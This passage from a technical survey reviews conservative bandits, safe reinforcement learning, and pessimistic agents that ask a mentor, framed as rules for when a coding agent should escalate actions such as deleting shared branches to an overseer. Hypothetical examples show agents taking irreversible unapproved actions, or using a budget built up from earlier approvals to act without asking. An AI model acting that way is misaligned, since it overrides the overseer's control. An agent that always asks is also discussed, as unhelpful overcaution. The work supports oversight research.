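The value of asking may be uncertain too, because *c* and *C* are guesses. Wu and colleagues estimate an unknown *μ*₀ from the rewards of baseline rounds, which barely changes the regret bound. For an agent, someone would have to score how disruptive each interruption was. Bounding the baseline and the action separately can also make the rule too cautious. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, considers an action identical to the baseline. If the reward of both lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9 and *α* = 0.1, comparing the action's lower bound with the baseline's upper bound gives 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.21, so the action appears to reduce the budget. But it adds at least 0.06, since both rewards are the same unknown number. In a simulation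 where the learner started with varied past data, bounding the difference directly reduced the share of rounds spent on the baseline from 88% to 19%. Re-evaluating old decisions with new data reduced it to 0.5%.

In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) also found that loose bounds cause most of the excess caution. When they let Conservative UCB check its true budget instead of a lower bound, its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB. Their own algorithm, CLUCB2, adds up the rewards it has received and subtracts a single margin. It also looks for other actions the budget allows before it falls back on the baseline. For instance, if the budget doesn't allow a coding agent to delete a branch, the agent might rename it instead, which is easy to undo and still useful. Another version checks the constraint only at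 scheduled checkpoints, which reduces regret but allows larger losses in between. It would suit an overseer who reviews the agent's work weekly and can reverse most of it.

These guarantees concern expected rewards, so a run of bad luck can still leave the actual total below the required level. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) instead constrains the rewards the learner has actually received (a *sample-path* constraint). Its algorithm, GenCB, leaves the baseline only if the total would still be high enough after a reward of zero in the current round. The constraint then holds with certainty, and the added regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

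For an agent, this would limit the actual number of unapproved actions, which is what an overseer cares about. But GenCB needs the result of every action. If no one reviews what the agent did without asking, GenCB must count each of those actions as zero to keep its guarantee certain, and its coverage can then never exceed *α*. With *α* = 0.1, the agent would have to ask about at least nine in ten decisions forever.

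### A constraint on every action

Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, removed the running total. Under their *stage-wise* constraint, the expected reward of each action must reach a threshold with high probability. In the earlier example, the threshold could be (1 − *α*)*μ*₀, or 0.72, and an action with a lower bound of zero would fail no matter how many questions the agent had asked. Setting *α* = 0 in this threshold gives the pessimistic rule.

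Khezeli and Bitar compared their algorithm with CLUCB in 250 simulated runs, with the threshold at 80% of the baseline's reward. CLUCB fell below the threshold early in learning, which its cumulative constraint permits. Their algorithm stayed above it in every run, although its regret grew faster at first. It explores by blending the baseline with a random alternative, as a doctor might add a little of a new drug to the usual treatment. An agent can't blend asking with deleting, but it doesn't need to, because asking already produces a verdict. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) also uses blending, and reduces the number of baseline rounds over *T* rounds from order √*T* to order log *T*.

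A stage-wise guarantee can still allow many violations over a long series of decisions. As *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) points out, if each check may fail with a constant probability *δ*, about *δT* of the *T* actions can violate the constraint. At *δ* = 0.05, that is 500 in 10,000. If a union bound is used to make all 10,000 checks hold together with 95% confidence, the agent needs 238 consecutive approvals, instead of 59, before its lower bound on approval exceeds 0.95.

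*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) fits escalation especially well because it treats reward and cost separately. The learner maximizes reward while keeping the expected cost of each action below a limit *τ*, and it knows at least one action that is safely under the limit. For an agent, the reward can be the action's usefulness and the cost can be the probability that the overseer would refuse it, with *τ* = *c*/*C*. Asking has a refusal probability of zero, so it can serve as the known safe action. Usefulness then can't make up for doubtful approval, as it could if both went into one score.

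Recent work keeps the per-action form of the constraint. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies it to learning across several tasks. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies it to a network of agents that share a baseline, and constrains the average of the agents' rewards. If each agent answered to a different team, an action could satisfy this constraint because most teams would approve it, even though one would refuse.

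An episode-wise constraint falls between the two forms. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the expected total reward to meet a threshold in every episode, such as one walk by a robot from start to finish. Surplus reward from earlier episodes can't be carried over. If an episode is one task for one user, the agent can't make up for bad work in one repository with good work in another. It could still offset a harmful step with good ones in the same task, a problem that constraints on whole policies share.

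### Rewards that change

A budget built up earlier is especially risky when conditions change. With *μ*₀ = 0.8 and *α* = 0.1, every approved action adds 0.28 to the budget, more than three times as much as a question does. After 1,000 approved actions in a familiar repository, a rule that counts received rewards would let the agent take 388 unapproved actions in a row in a new one. In rules that rely on lower bounds, the bounds may also be out of date. Cheng says his results don't establish robustness to drifting parameters.

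Wu and colleagues also studied a version of the problem in which an adversary sets the rewards of every arm except the baseline. The constraint still holds because the learner checks the rewards it has actually received, but the added regret rises to order *KL*²/(*αμ*₀)². With *αμ*₀ = 0.08, dividing by (*αμ*₀)² rather than *αμ*₀ makes the added regret 12.5 times larger. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

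*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) allows losses that change arbitrarily and measures the learner's loss relative to the baseline as a difference instead of a fraction. Its algorithm, DUET, chooses at random between the baseline and a learning algorithm. It gives the learning algorithm more weight once the data show that other actions do better than the baseline, and restarts more cautiously when the learning algorithm does badly. DUET's expected extra loss compared with always following the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

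However, the baseline must give every arm some chance of being observed. Hu and colleagues proved that, without this, such tight protection can force the learner's loss relative to the best action to grow almost in proportion to *T*. Asking could meet the condition only if the agent sometimes asked about every kind of action, including those it never expects to take. The protection also holds only on average over possible runs. The learner is measured against the best fixed action in hindsight, so DUET isn't guaranteed to keep up with an overseer who changes policy.

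### Where a running budget fits

A cumulative budget makes sense when an agent takes many small actions that are easy to undo, such as sorting files or reformatting code. A wrong edit wastes a few seconds of the user's time, and the user cares about the total over a month. Checking each edit against a strict threshold would take more attention than the mistakes do. The budget also gives the overseer one figure to set. A fixed allowance, such as the equivalent of 20 questions, is easier to interpret than a fraction. Cheng's ledger includes such an allowance, but alongside *α* rather than in place of it.

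The budget doesn't make sense when one action can do damage that the others don't repair. If the agent deletes a colleague's branch, the hundred questions it asked beforehand don't bring the branch back. Keeping a separate budget for each kind of action would prevent questions about formatting from allowing the agent to delete something without asking, but nine questions about deletions would still allow one such deletion. Irreversible actions therefore need the stage-wise rule, with *α* at or near zero, even if some are so rare that the agent never stops asking about them.

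## Safe reinforcement learning with high-probability constraints

Over a long task, a rule that checks each action separately can still allow too many actions that the overseer would refuse. Suppose a coding agent needs 100 actions to move a project to a new database, and the overseer would approve each one with probability 0.99. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the overseer would approve all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they are dependent, the chance could be anywhere from 0%, when every task contains exactly one refusal, to 99%, when all the refusals fall in the same 1% of tasks.

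For a 100-action task to have a 95% chance of passing in full, each action needs an approval probability of about 0.9995. This is enough even if the verdicts are dependent, because the union bound limits the chance of any refusal to 100 × 0.0005, or 5%. But certifying 0.9995 from a tally takes about 5,990 approvals without a refusal for each kind of action in the task.

The agent can instead collect verdicts on whole tasks. If it asks about every action and the overseer refuses nothing in 59 tasks, the lower bound on the chance that a new task would pass is 0.95. That takes 5,900 questions, about as many as before, but they cover all kinds of action together. The bound assumes that the tasks are independent of one another, but it allows actions within a task to be dependent. The trial can still miss a rare action. If one task in 200 involves deleting a shared branch, there is a 74% chance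 that none of the 59 does.

Safe reinforcement learning has produced methods that certify whole policies and whole tasks as well as single actions.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a series of states. In each state the agent takes an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and each episode lasts *H* steps. The *constrained* version adds a cost to each step and limits the expected total:

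maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *τ*.

For escalation, the cost can again represent refusal, with a cost of 1 for each unapproved action and 0 for everything else, including questions. The expected total cost is then the expected number of unapproved actions in a task, which is 1 for a task of 100 actions that each have a 0.99 chance of approval. With *τ* = 0.05, at most 5% of tasks can contain an unapproved action, because the chance of at least one is never higher than the expected number.

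A limit on total risk doesn't restrict which actions carry that risk. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) also point out in *DOPE* that the best policy under such a limit may have to choose actions at random. For example, a policy that deletes a shared branch without asking in one task out of 20 meets a limit of 0.05, even if the overseer would refuse the deletion every time. A threshold applied to each action would never allow the agent to make that deletion without asking.

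The agent has to estimate the costs and the transition probabilities, so whether its policy stays within the limit depends partly on luck. Suppose 100 teams each train an agent on their own records, and the limit is an unapproved action in 5% of tasks. A guarantee that holds *on average* limits only the average over all the teams, so it allows 95 agents that never take an unapproved action and five that take one in every task. A guarantee that holds *with probability 1 − δ*, for *δ* = 0.05, gives each team at least a 95% chance of an agent within the limit. It doesn't restrict the remaining agents, and if they took an unapproved action in every task, the average over all teams could reach 9.75%. The second guarantee is usually more useful to a team that will deploy only one agent.

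### Testing a policy before deployment

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method that tests a new policy for safety before deployment. The method uses a fifth of the recorded runs of an existing policy to choose one promising candidate, then uses the other four-fifths to compute a lower confidence bound on how well that candidate would perform. If the bound reaches a level the user has set, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in use. The method tests only one candidate because testing even two on the same data could double the error rate.

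The new policy has never run, so the method reweights the old runs. At each step, it divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's, and the product of these ratios is the run's weight. Over long tasks, the weights can grow so large that a handful of runs dominate the estimate. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the run gets a weight of almost 14,000. In Mountain Car, a small simulated driving problem, a bound with no simplifying assumptions allowed a change of policy after 900 runs, or after 400 when the search stayed close to the old policy. A bootstrap, which approximates the bound by resampling the data, needed as few as 50. The tests wrongly accepted less than 0.6% of policies, against the 5% allowed.

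An escalation trigger can be easier to test. While the agent asks about every action, it carries out the ones the overseer approves, so the record shows what would have happened under any trigger, up to the first action that the trigger would have let through without asking and the overseer did not approve. With 74 recorded tasks, a developer can use 15 to choose a trigger and 59 to test it. The agent keeps asking about everything until a trigger passes the test. This method works only if the overseer answers just yes or no, because advice would change what the agent does next.

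Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to other kinds of machine learning and to any measure of bad behavior that a user can estimate from data. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

Here *D* is the training data, *a*(*D*) is the solution the algorithm returns, and *g* is above zero when that solution behaves unacceptably. In simulations of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, a standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it improved on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

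*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) notes that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is also Seldonian. Such an algorithm corresponds to an agent that always asks, and the objective has to discourage that behavior.

Repeated tests weaken the guarantee. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's bound on the chance of ever accepting an unsafe policy over *k* tests from 2*δ* to *kδ*. With *δ* = 0.05 and a new test every week, the bound reaches 100% after 20 weeks. For 95% confidence over a year, a developer can divide the allowed 5% error equally among the 52 tests. Each test then needs 136 tasks without a refusal instead of 59.

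### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, let the agent change its policy after every episode while keeping each one within the limit. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a known policy whose expected cost is below *τ*. The difference between that cost and *τ* is the *Slater gap*, *κ*, which is the room the agent has for error. Before each episode, the algorithm goes through four steps:

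1. From counts of past steps, estimate the reward and cost of every action in every state, and the probability of each next state.
2. Raise each reward estimate by a bonus and each cost estimate by a margin. Both are larger for actions the agent has rarely taken in that state.
3. Compute the expected cost of the known safe policy with the raised costs. If it is at or above the midpoint between the policy's true cost and *τ*, run the safe policy.
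4. Otherwise, take all the policies whose expected cost is at most *τ* with the raised costs, and run the one with the highest raised reward.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, OptPess-LP's policy has an expected cost of at most *τ* in every episode. As in UCB, the reward bonus encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions, which the cost margin alone would discourage. An agent that can ask would use the optimistic reward estimates to choose which action to propose and the pessimistic cost estimates to decide whether to ask first. OptPess-LP uses both sets of estimates before the episode begins, to choose a policy for every state the agent might reach.

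The margin can still keep the agent on the safe policy for a long time. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, this happened even in a problem with three states. Their own algorithm, DOPE, is optimistic about the transition probabilities as well as the reward. It runs the safe policy for a fixed number of episodes and then solves a problem similar to step 4. In their simulations, DOPE reached good policies sooner than OptPess-LP, and neither algorithm exceeded the limit.

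The number of initial episodes is of order *S*²*AH*⁴/*κ*², for *S* states and *A* actions. An agent that begins by asking about everything has an expected cost of zero, so *κ* = *τ*. This is the largest possible gap, but it is small when the limit *τ* is strict. With 10 states, two actions, 100 steps and *τ* = 0.05, the formula gives eight trillion episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors.

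Testing one fixed policy takes 59 tasks because the resulting bound only has to hold for that policy. DOPE's bound has to hold for whichever policy the algorithm chooses later, and it relies on a model whose errors add up over 100 steps. The formula comes from a worst-case proof, so real problems may need far fewer episodes. But both algorithms have to count visits to every state, and a coding agent hardly ever encounters exactly the same state twice.

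### Growing a set of certified actions

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt for problems in which every trial has to stay above a safety threshold. An engineer tuning a robot, for example, can't try settings that might make it crash. SafeOpt starts with a few settings that the engineer knows to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the result at untried points with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data, and computes a lower and an upper bound at each point. A new point *x*′ joins the safe set if some point *x* already in the set satisfies

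*ℓ*(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*,

where *ℓ*(*x*) is the lower bound at *x*, *d* is the distance between the points and *h* is the threshold. *L*, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the most the true value can change per unit of distance. Within the safe set, SafeOpt looks for points that might give the best result and points whose trial might bring in new neighbors. It tries the most uncertain of these, updates the model and repeats.

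If SafeOpt were used to decide when to ask, the agent could take any action in the certified set and would ask about the rest. Suppose deleting a merged local branch has a lower bound of 0.97, the threshold *h* is 0.95, and approval changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. The agent can then take every action within 0.2 units of that deletion without asking, including ones the overseer has never seen. SafeOpt's bounds hold for all points and all rounds together with probability 1 − *δ*, so the risk of a failed bound doesn't grow with the number of decisions. The risk of a refusal still grows, so *h* has to be about 0.9995 for a 100-step task.

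The main difficulty is that *L* may have to be large. The commands for deleting a local and a shared branch look much alike, but the overseer might approve the first 99% of the time and the second 5%. If the distance between them is 0.1, *L* must be at least 9.4, and the lower bound of 0.97 then certifies only actions within about 0.002 units. A distance that accounted for who else uses the branch would place the two deletions farther apart, but someone has to realize beforehand that this matters.

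Another limitation of SafeOpt and similar methods is that they may never reach the best option if unsafe points separate it from the starting set, according to *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020). An agent that can ask avoids this limitation because it can ask directly about an action beyond the unsafe points.

| Method | What the bound certifies | When the agent asks | Main requirement besides a safe fallback |
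|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | One fixed policy | About everything, until a trigger passes | Independent tasks from an unchanging source |
| OptPess-LP, DOPE | The policy for each episode | Wherever that policy chooses to ask | A short list of states and a fresh start each episode |
| SafeOpt | Each action | About any action outside the certified set | A known limit on how fast approval changes |

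### Assumptions and recent relaxations

All three designs need a safe starting point, which for an agent is usually to ask the overseer. But asking in the middle of a task can cause harm. If the agent pauses halfway through moving a database, the service may stay offline until the overseer replies. The agent should therefore ask before it starts a sequence of actions that it can't safely interrupt.

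The guarantees are weaker when no safe policy is available. A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues requires only that a safe policy exists and that its constraint value is known. The algorithm may exceed the limit while it learns, but the total excess stays below a constant however many episodes it runs. Li and colleagues extract an approximately safe policy from past records, provided there are enough of them.

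OptPess-LP also requires a known limit on the spread of the noise in each observation. Yes-or-no verdicts meet this requirement automatically because they always lie between 0 and 1. SafeOpt's proof is harder to apply in practice because its bounds are often too wide to be useful. Implementations have used a constant width instead, such as two standard deviations. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran SafeOpt with that width 10,000 times on a test function, and 2,862 of the runs violated the safety threshold.

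Even the proven width depends on an upper limit for the function's *norm*, which is roughly a measure of how sharply the function varies. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive such a limit from what they know about a system. Their alternative, LoSBO, requires only a known *L* and a maximum size for the noise to be safe. These assumptions suit physical measurements better than verdicts. An overseer can still approve an action whose true approval rate is 0.05. If an approval counts as 1, the error is 0.95, and when the noise can be that large, a single approval is almost no evidence of a high approval rate.

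*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data. An estimate that is too low can lead to unsafe trials, and one that is far too high can stop exploration early. The method generates random functions that fit the observations so far and takes a high value among their norms as the estimate. The safety proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, which would be hard to check when the true function is an overseer's approval.

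The 2024 paper rejects estimating *L* from data because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. This objection is weaker for an AI agent, which can collect data by asking its overseer questions instead of acting.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) requires neither a correct model class nor tuned parameters. Its method limits how much more likely a new policy can be than a safe one to take any given action. It starts with the strictest limit and loosens it as long as the estimated risk, with a conservative adjustment, stays within the user's tolerance. The risk at each limit is estimated by reweighting the safe policy's data. A developer replacing the model behind an agent could use this method to set how far the new version may depart from the old one, based on verdicts on the old version's proposals. The new version could never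 propose an action that had zero probability under the old one. The guarantee holds on average rather than with probability 1 − *δ*, and only if the environment stays the same.

OptPess-LP and DOPE also assume that every episode starts fresh. In practice, a branch the agent deleted from a shared server is still missing when the next task begins, so one bad episode can make later ones worse. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for both resets and a known safe policy by letting the agent ask a mentor for help.

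## Pessimistic agents that can ask a mentor

Without resets, prior knowledge or help, no learner can be safe. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell," in which an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. If two worlds differ only in which action is the good one, the agent has the same information in both, so it chooses each action with the same probability in both. In at least one of them, it therefore has at least a 50% chance of ending up in Hell. It can't learn from the mistake, because there is no second attempt. Deleting the only copy of a shared branch is a similar gamble, since the agent finds out whether anyone needed the branch only after it is gone.

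Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error. Sometimes the assumption is hidden in the definition of success. If success means doing as well as possible from the current position, an agent in Hell succeeds, because all its remaining actions are equally good. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that, under an assumption about the environment, agents guaranteed to become optimal in roughly this sense end up destroyed or incapacitated.

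Asking for help solves the problem because the agent can find out which of the two actions to take before it takes either. In this literature, the overseer is called a *mentor* and usually chooses the agent's action instead of approving or rejecting one the agent proposes.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent for worlds with irreversible errors. It has a large set of *world-models*, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the entire history so far. It assigns each model a probability and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. At every step, it does the following:

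1. Rank the world-models by probability and keep the most probable ones until they cover more than a share *β* of the agent's belief, such as 95%.
2. For each possible plan, compute the expected future reward in every model it kept. The lowest of these figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. Select the plan with the highest pessimistic value, *Y*.
4. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and compute the reward *X* that this mentor would earn in this world.
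5. Draw a positive random number *Z*. If *X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* = 0, let the mentor choose the next action. Otherwise, follow the selected plan.

Suppose an agent gives 90% probability to a model in which nobody uses the old branches, 8% to a model in which a colleague depends on them and deleting them ends all reward, and 2% to various others. Deletion is worth 0.8 in the first model and 0 in the second, while listing the branches is worth 0.5 in both. On average, deletion is worth at least 0.72, so an agent that maximized expected reward would delete. The pessimistic agent would also delete with *β* = 0.85, because it keeps only the first model. With *β* = 0.95, it keeps the first two, so deletion has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent lists the branches.

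Whether the agent also asks the mentor depends on how much better the mentor might do. If *X* is 0.8 and *Z* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers when *Z* is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If the mentor then deletes the branches and nothing bad follows, the second model loses probability and eventually drops out of the set. The agent relies on the mentor to explore because pessimism alone would keep it from ever finding this out.

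Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. This is because the agent keeps deferring from time to time as long as the mentor might do clearly better. It observes the results of the mentor's actions and corrects its pessimistic estimates of them. Once these estimates are accurate, it can follow the mentor's policy, or a better one, without asking.

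Their third result concerns events without precedent. For any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of a shared branch, the probability that the agent's own action ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − *β*) / (*r* · *w*),

where *w* is the initial probability of the true world-model. The proof imagines a twin of that model, which is identical until the event happens and pays no reward ever after. No observation can tell the two apart before then, so the twin always has a fixed fraction *r* of the true model's probability. If *β* is high enough for the agent to keep the twin, any plan that would cause the event immediately has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then picks a different plan, or defers if every plan is worth zero.

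Nobody has to describe the event in advance or know that it is bad. The event only has to be simple enough to compute that the agent's models include the twin. But *β* may have to be extremely high. With *w* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.001, keeping the probability below 5% requires a *β* of 0.9999995. If the agent first watches the mentor until the true model has nearly all the probability, 0.99995 is enough.

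The theorem also applies equally to good and bad novelties, so it discourages a first message to a new colleague as much as a first deletion. A single precedent ends the protection, so after the mentor has deleted one shared branch, the theorem no longer covers "deleting a shared branch," although it still covers narrower events, such as deleting one that contains unmerged work.

This generality makes the agent intractable except in very simple settings. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models. That assumption is easy to accept if the agent considers every computable model, but the calculation then becomes infeasible. A shorter list may leave out the true model. The two long-run results also don't establish how many questions the agent will ask. A very high *β* can stop it from acting at all. *Safety cases for Pessimism* points out that this happens when every action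 could plausibly end badly, and that the remedy is more data showing that some actions turned out fine.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers, built a simpler version with Cohen as its research mentor. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, their agent learns a distribution over each action's future reward and judges the action by a low quantile of that distribution, instead of by the worst of many world-models. They tested it on a small grid surrounded by cliffs, with a mentor that moved randomly but safely. The agent eventually stopped asking for help, earned more reward than the mentor and never fell off a cliff.

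### Bounding what the mentor would do

Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't simply copy its mentor, even when *β* is very high. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. The agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever *β* is. That is an improvement if the reward captures what the overseer wants, but it may not be if the reward leaves something out.

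Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that doesn't use rewards. It keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, one model might give "delete" a probability of 0.7 and "leave alone" 0.3, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then deletes the branch with probability 0.4, leaves it alone with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3. When the models agree, it doesn't ask.

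Of these designs, this one is closest to a lower confidence bound on approval, but it bounds the probability that the mentor would *choose* an action, which can be much lower than the probability that the mentor would approve of it. For example, an overseer who renames half of all old branches and deletes the other half might be happy with either action. The agent also doesn't need an action's probability to exceed a threshold before taking it. If the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the mentor assigns to an action is 0.02, the agent can take that action, but only 2% of the time. If the true mentor is among those models, the mentor would take the action at least that often.

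Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the agent asks less and less, and that events that would be unlikely with the mentor in charge remain unlikely with the agent in charge. They also tested the agent in a simulated travel agency with three clients, who quit if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The agent started with about half a million models of the mentor. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times per run and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of its recommendations. The agent's models always included a correct model of the mentor, which might not be the case with a real overseer.

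### Why some agents can never stop asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced beliefs about the world with similarity between cases. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. It relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that using the mentor's answer from a similar case adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the two cases. *L* has much the same role as the Lipschitz constant in SafeOpt.

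Even so, they proved that if the share of decisions an agent asks about falls to zero, the agent is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible cases into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions across 10,000 sections, with *L* = 1, and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and in those the agent can only guess between two actions, so it will be wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.000025, but together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 0.00001.

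An agent can avoid this problem if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Suppose the mentor deletes branches that nobody has touched for at least *n* days, where *n* is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. A learner that sees every answer can follow the majority of the rules that still fit. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the number of mistakes that even the best learner might have to make when it sees every answer. If this dimension is finite, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm makes both the share of decisions on which the agent asks and the added chance of catastrophe fall to zero as the number of decisions grows. A weaker condition, a finite *VC dimension*, is enough if the cases don't cluster too tightly.

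The agent can therefore eventually work alone if its overseer applies a few consistent rules, but it has to keep asking if new repositories keep appearing, each with its own unwritten rules.

### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It uses three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

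The first starts with a learner that sees the correct answer every time. The new learner asks at random in *k* of its *T* decisions on average and learns only from those answers. It makes about *T*/*k* times as many mistakes as the original learner, but the number stays limited if the class of policies is learnable.

The second reduction adds the trigger for asking. Before acting, the agent finds the nearest earlier question that the mentor answered with the action it is about to take. If the distance exceeds a threshold *ε*, it asks. An agent about to delete a branch therefore compares the case only with branches the mentor chose to delete, no matter how many similar branches the mentor left alone. The learner limits the number of mistakes and the distance test limits the added risk of each to *Lε*, so the total is at most the number of mistakes times *Lε*.

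The third reduction needs no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's loss of reward relative to the mentor into the part from being in worse situations and the part from choosing worse actions in them. If the total added risk over *T* decisions is *R*, the agent loses at most (*T* + 1)*R* in reward. When *R* falls to zero as *T* grows, the average loss per decision does too. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for worlds with irreversible errors and infinitely many states.

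The weakness is the number of questions. With *n* numbers to describe each case, the bound grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constants, this gives:

| Numbers describing a case | Share of questions over a million decisions | Decisions needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The agent has to cover the space of cases with past questions, and that space grows exponentially with each number added to the description of a case. Starting from a record of the mentor's past decisions could reduce the questions considerably. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it also needs exact distances, which is like needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and nobody has built one. The agent doesn't have to know *L*, but a large *L*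 still increases the risk.

### Three reasons to ask

A bound on approval, a low pessimistic value and a large distance from past questions will often lead an agent to ask at different times:

| Situation | Lower bound on approval | Pessimistic value | Distance from past questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of action, probably harmless | Asks | Prefers a safer plan, or asks if the mentor might do much better | Asks |
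| A familiar kind of action that the overseer refuses half the time | Asks every time | Asks only if the mentor might earn more | Follows the policy it has learned, with occasional random questions |
| An action the overseer approves because its danger is hard to see | Acts once it has enough approvals | Avoids the action if a plausible model predicts the harm | Acts if the mentor did the same in a similar case |

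The approval bound is by far the easiest to compute, because it needs only a record of verdicts, not a model of the world. It also solves the Heaven or Hell problem if the overseer knows the answer, because the overseer gives a verdict before the agent acts. But the agent can't use it to detect harm that the overseer overlooks.

The 2024 impossibility result also applies to a fixed threshold. The threshold lets the agent stop asking about a familiar kind of action only by accepting a small chance of refusal each time, and these chances can add up over many decisions, as they did in the 100-action task. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms can do better when the mentor follows one consistent policy from a learnable class, because the agent can then also learn about other cases from each answer.

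### Experiments

The tests with trained agents don't check these guarantees directly, but they show how simple triggers behave. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and a second agent, trained on those levels, served as the mentor.

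Asking helped under every trigger. But agents that asked when unsure of their next move mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. A novelty detector did better, though only about as well as asking at random. To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two on the test levels. The trigger that used the screen image made the agent ask in 11.4% of moments when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The trigger that used only the agent's internal representation made it ask more often when the coin was absent. That representation seemed not to include the coin, and an agent can't recognize a case as unfamiliar if it doesn't represent the feature that makes it so.

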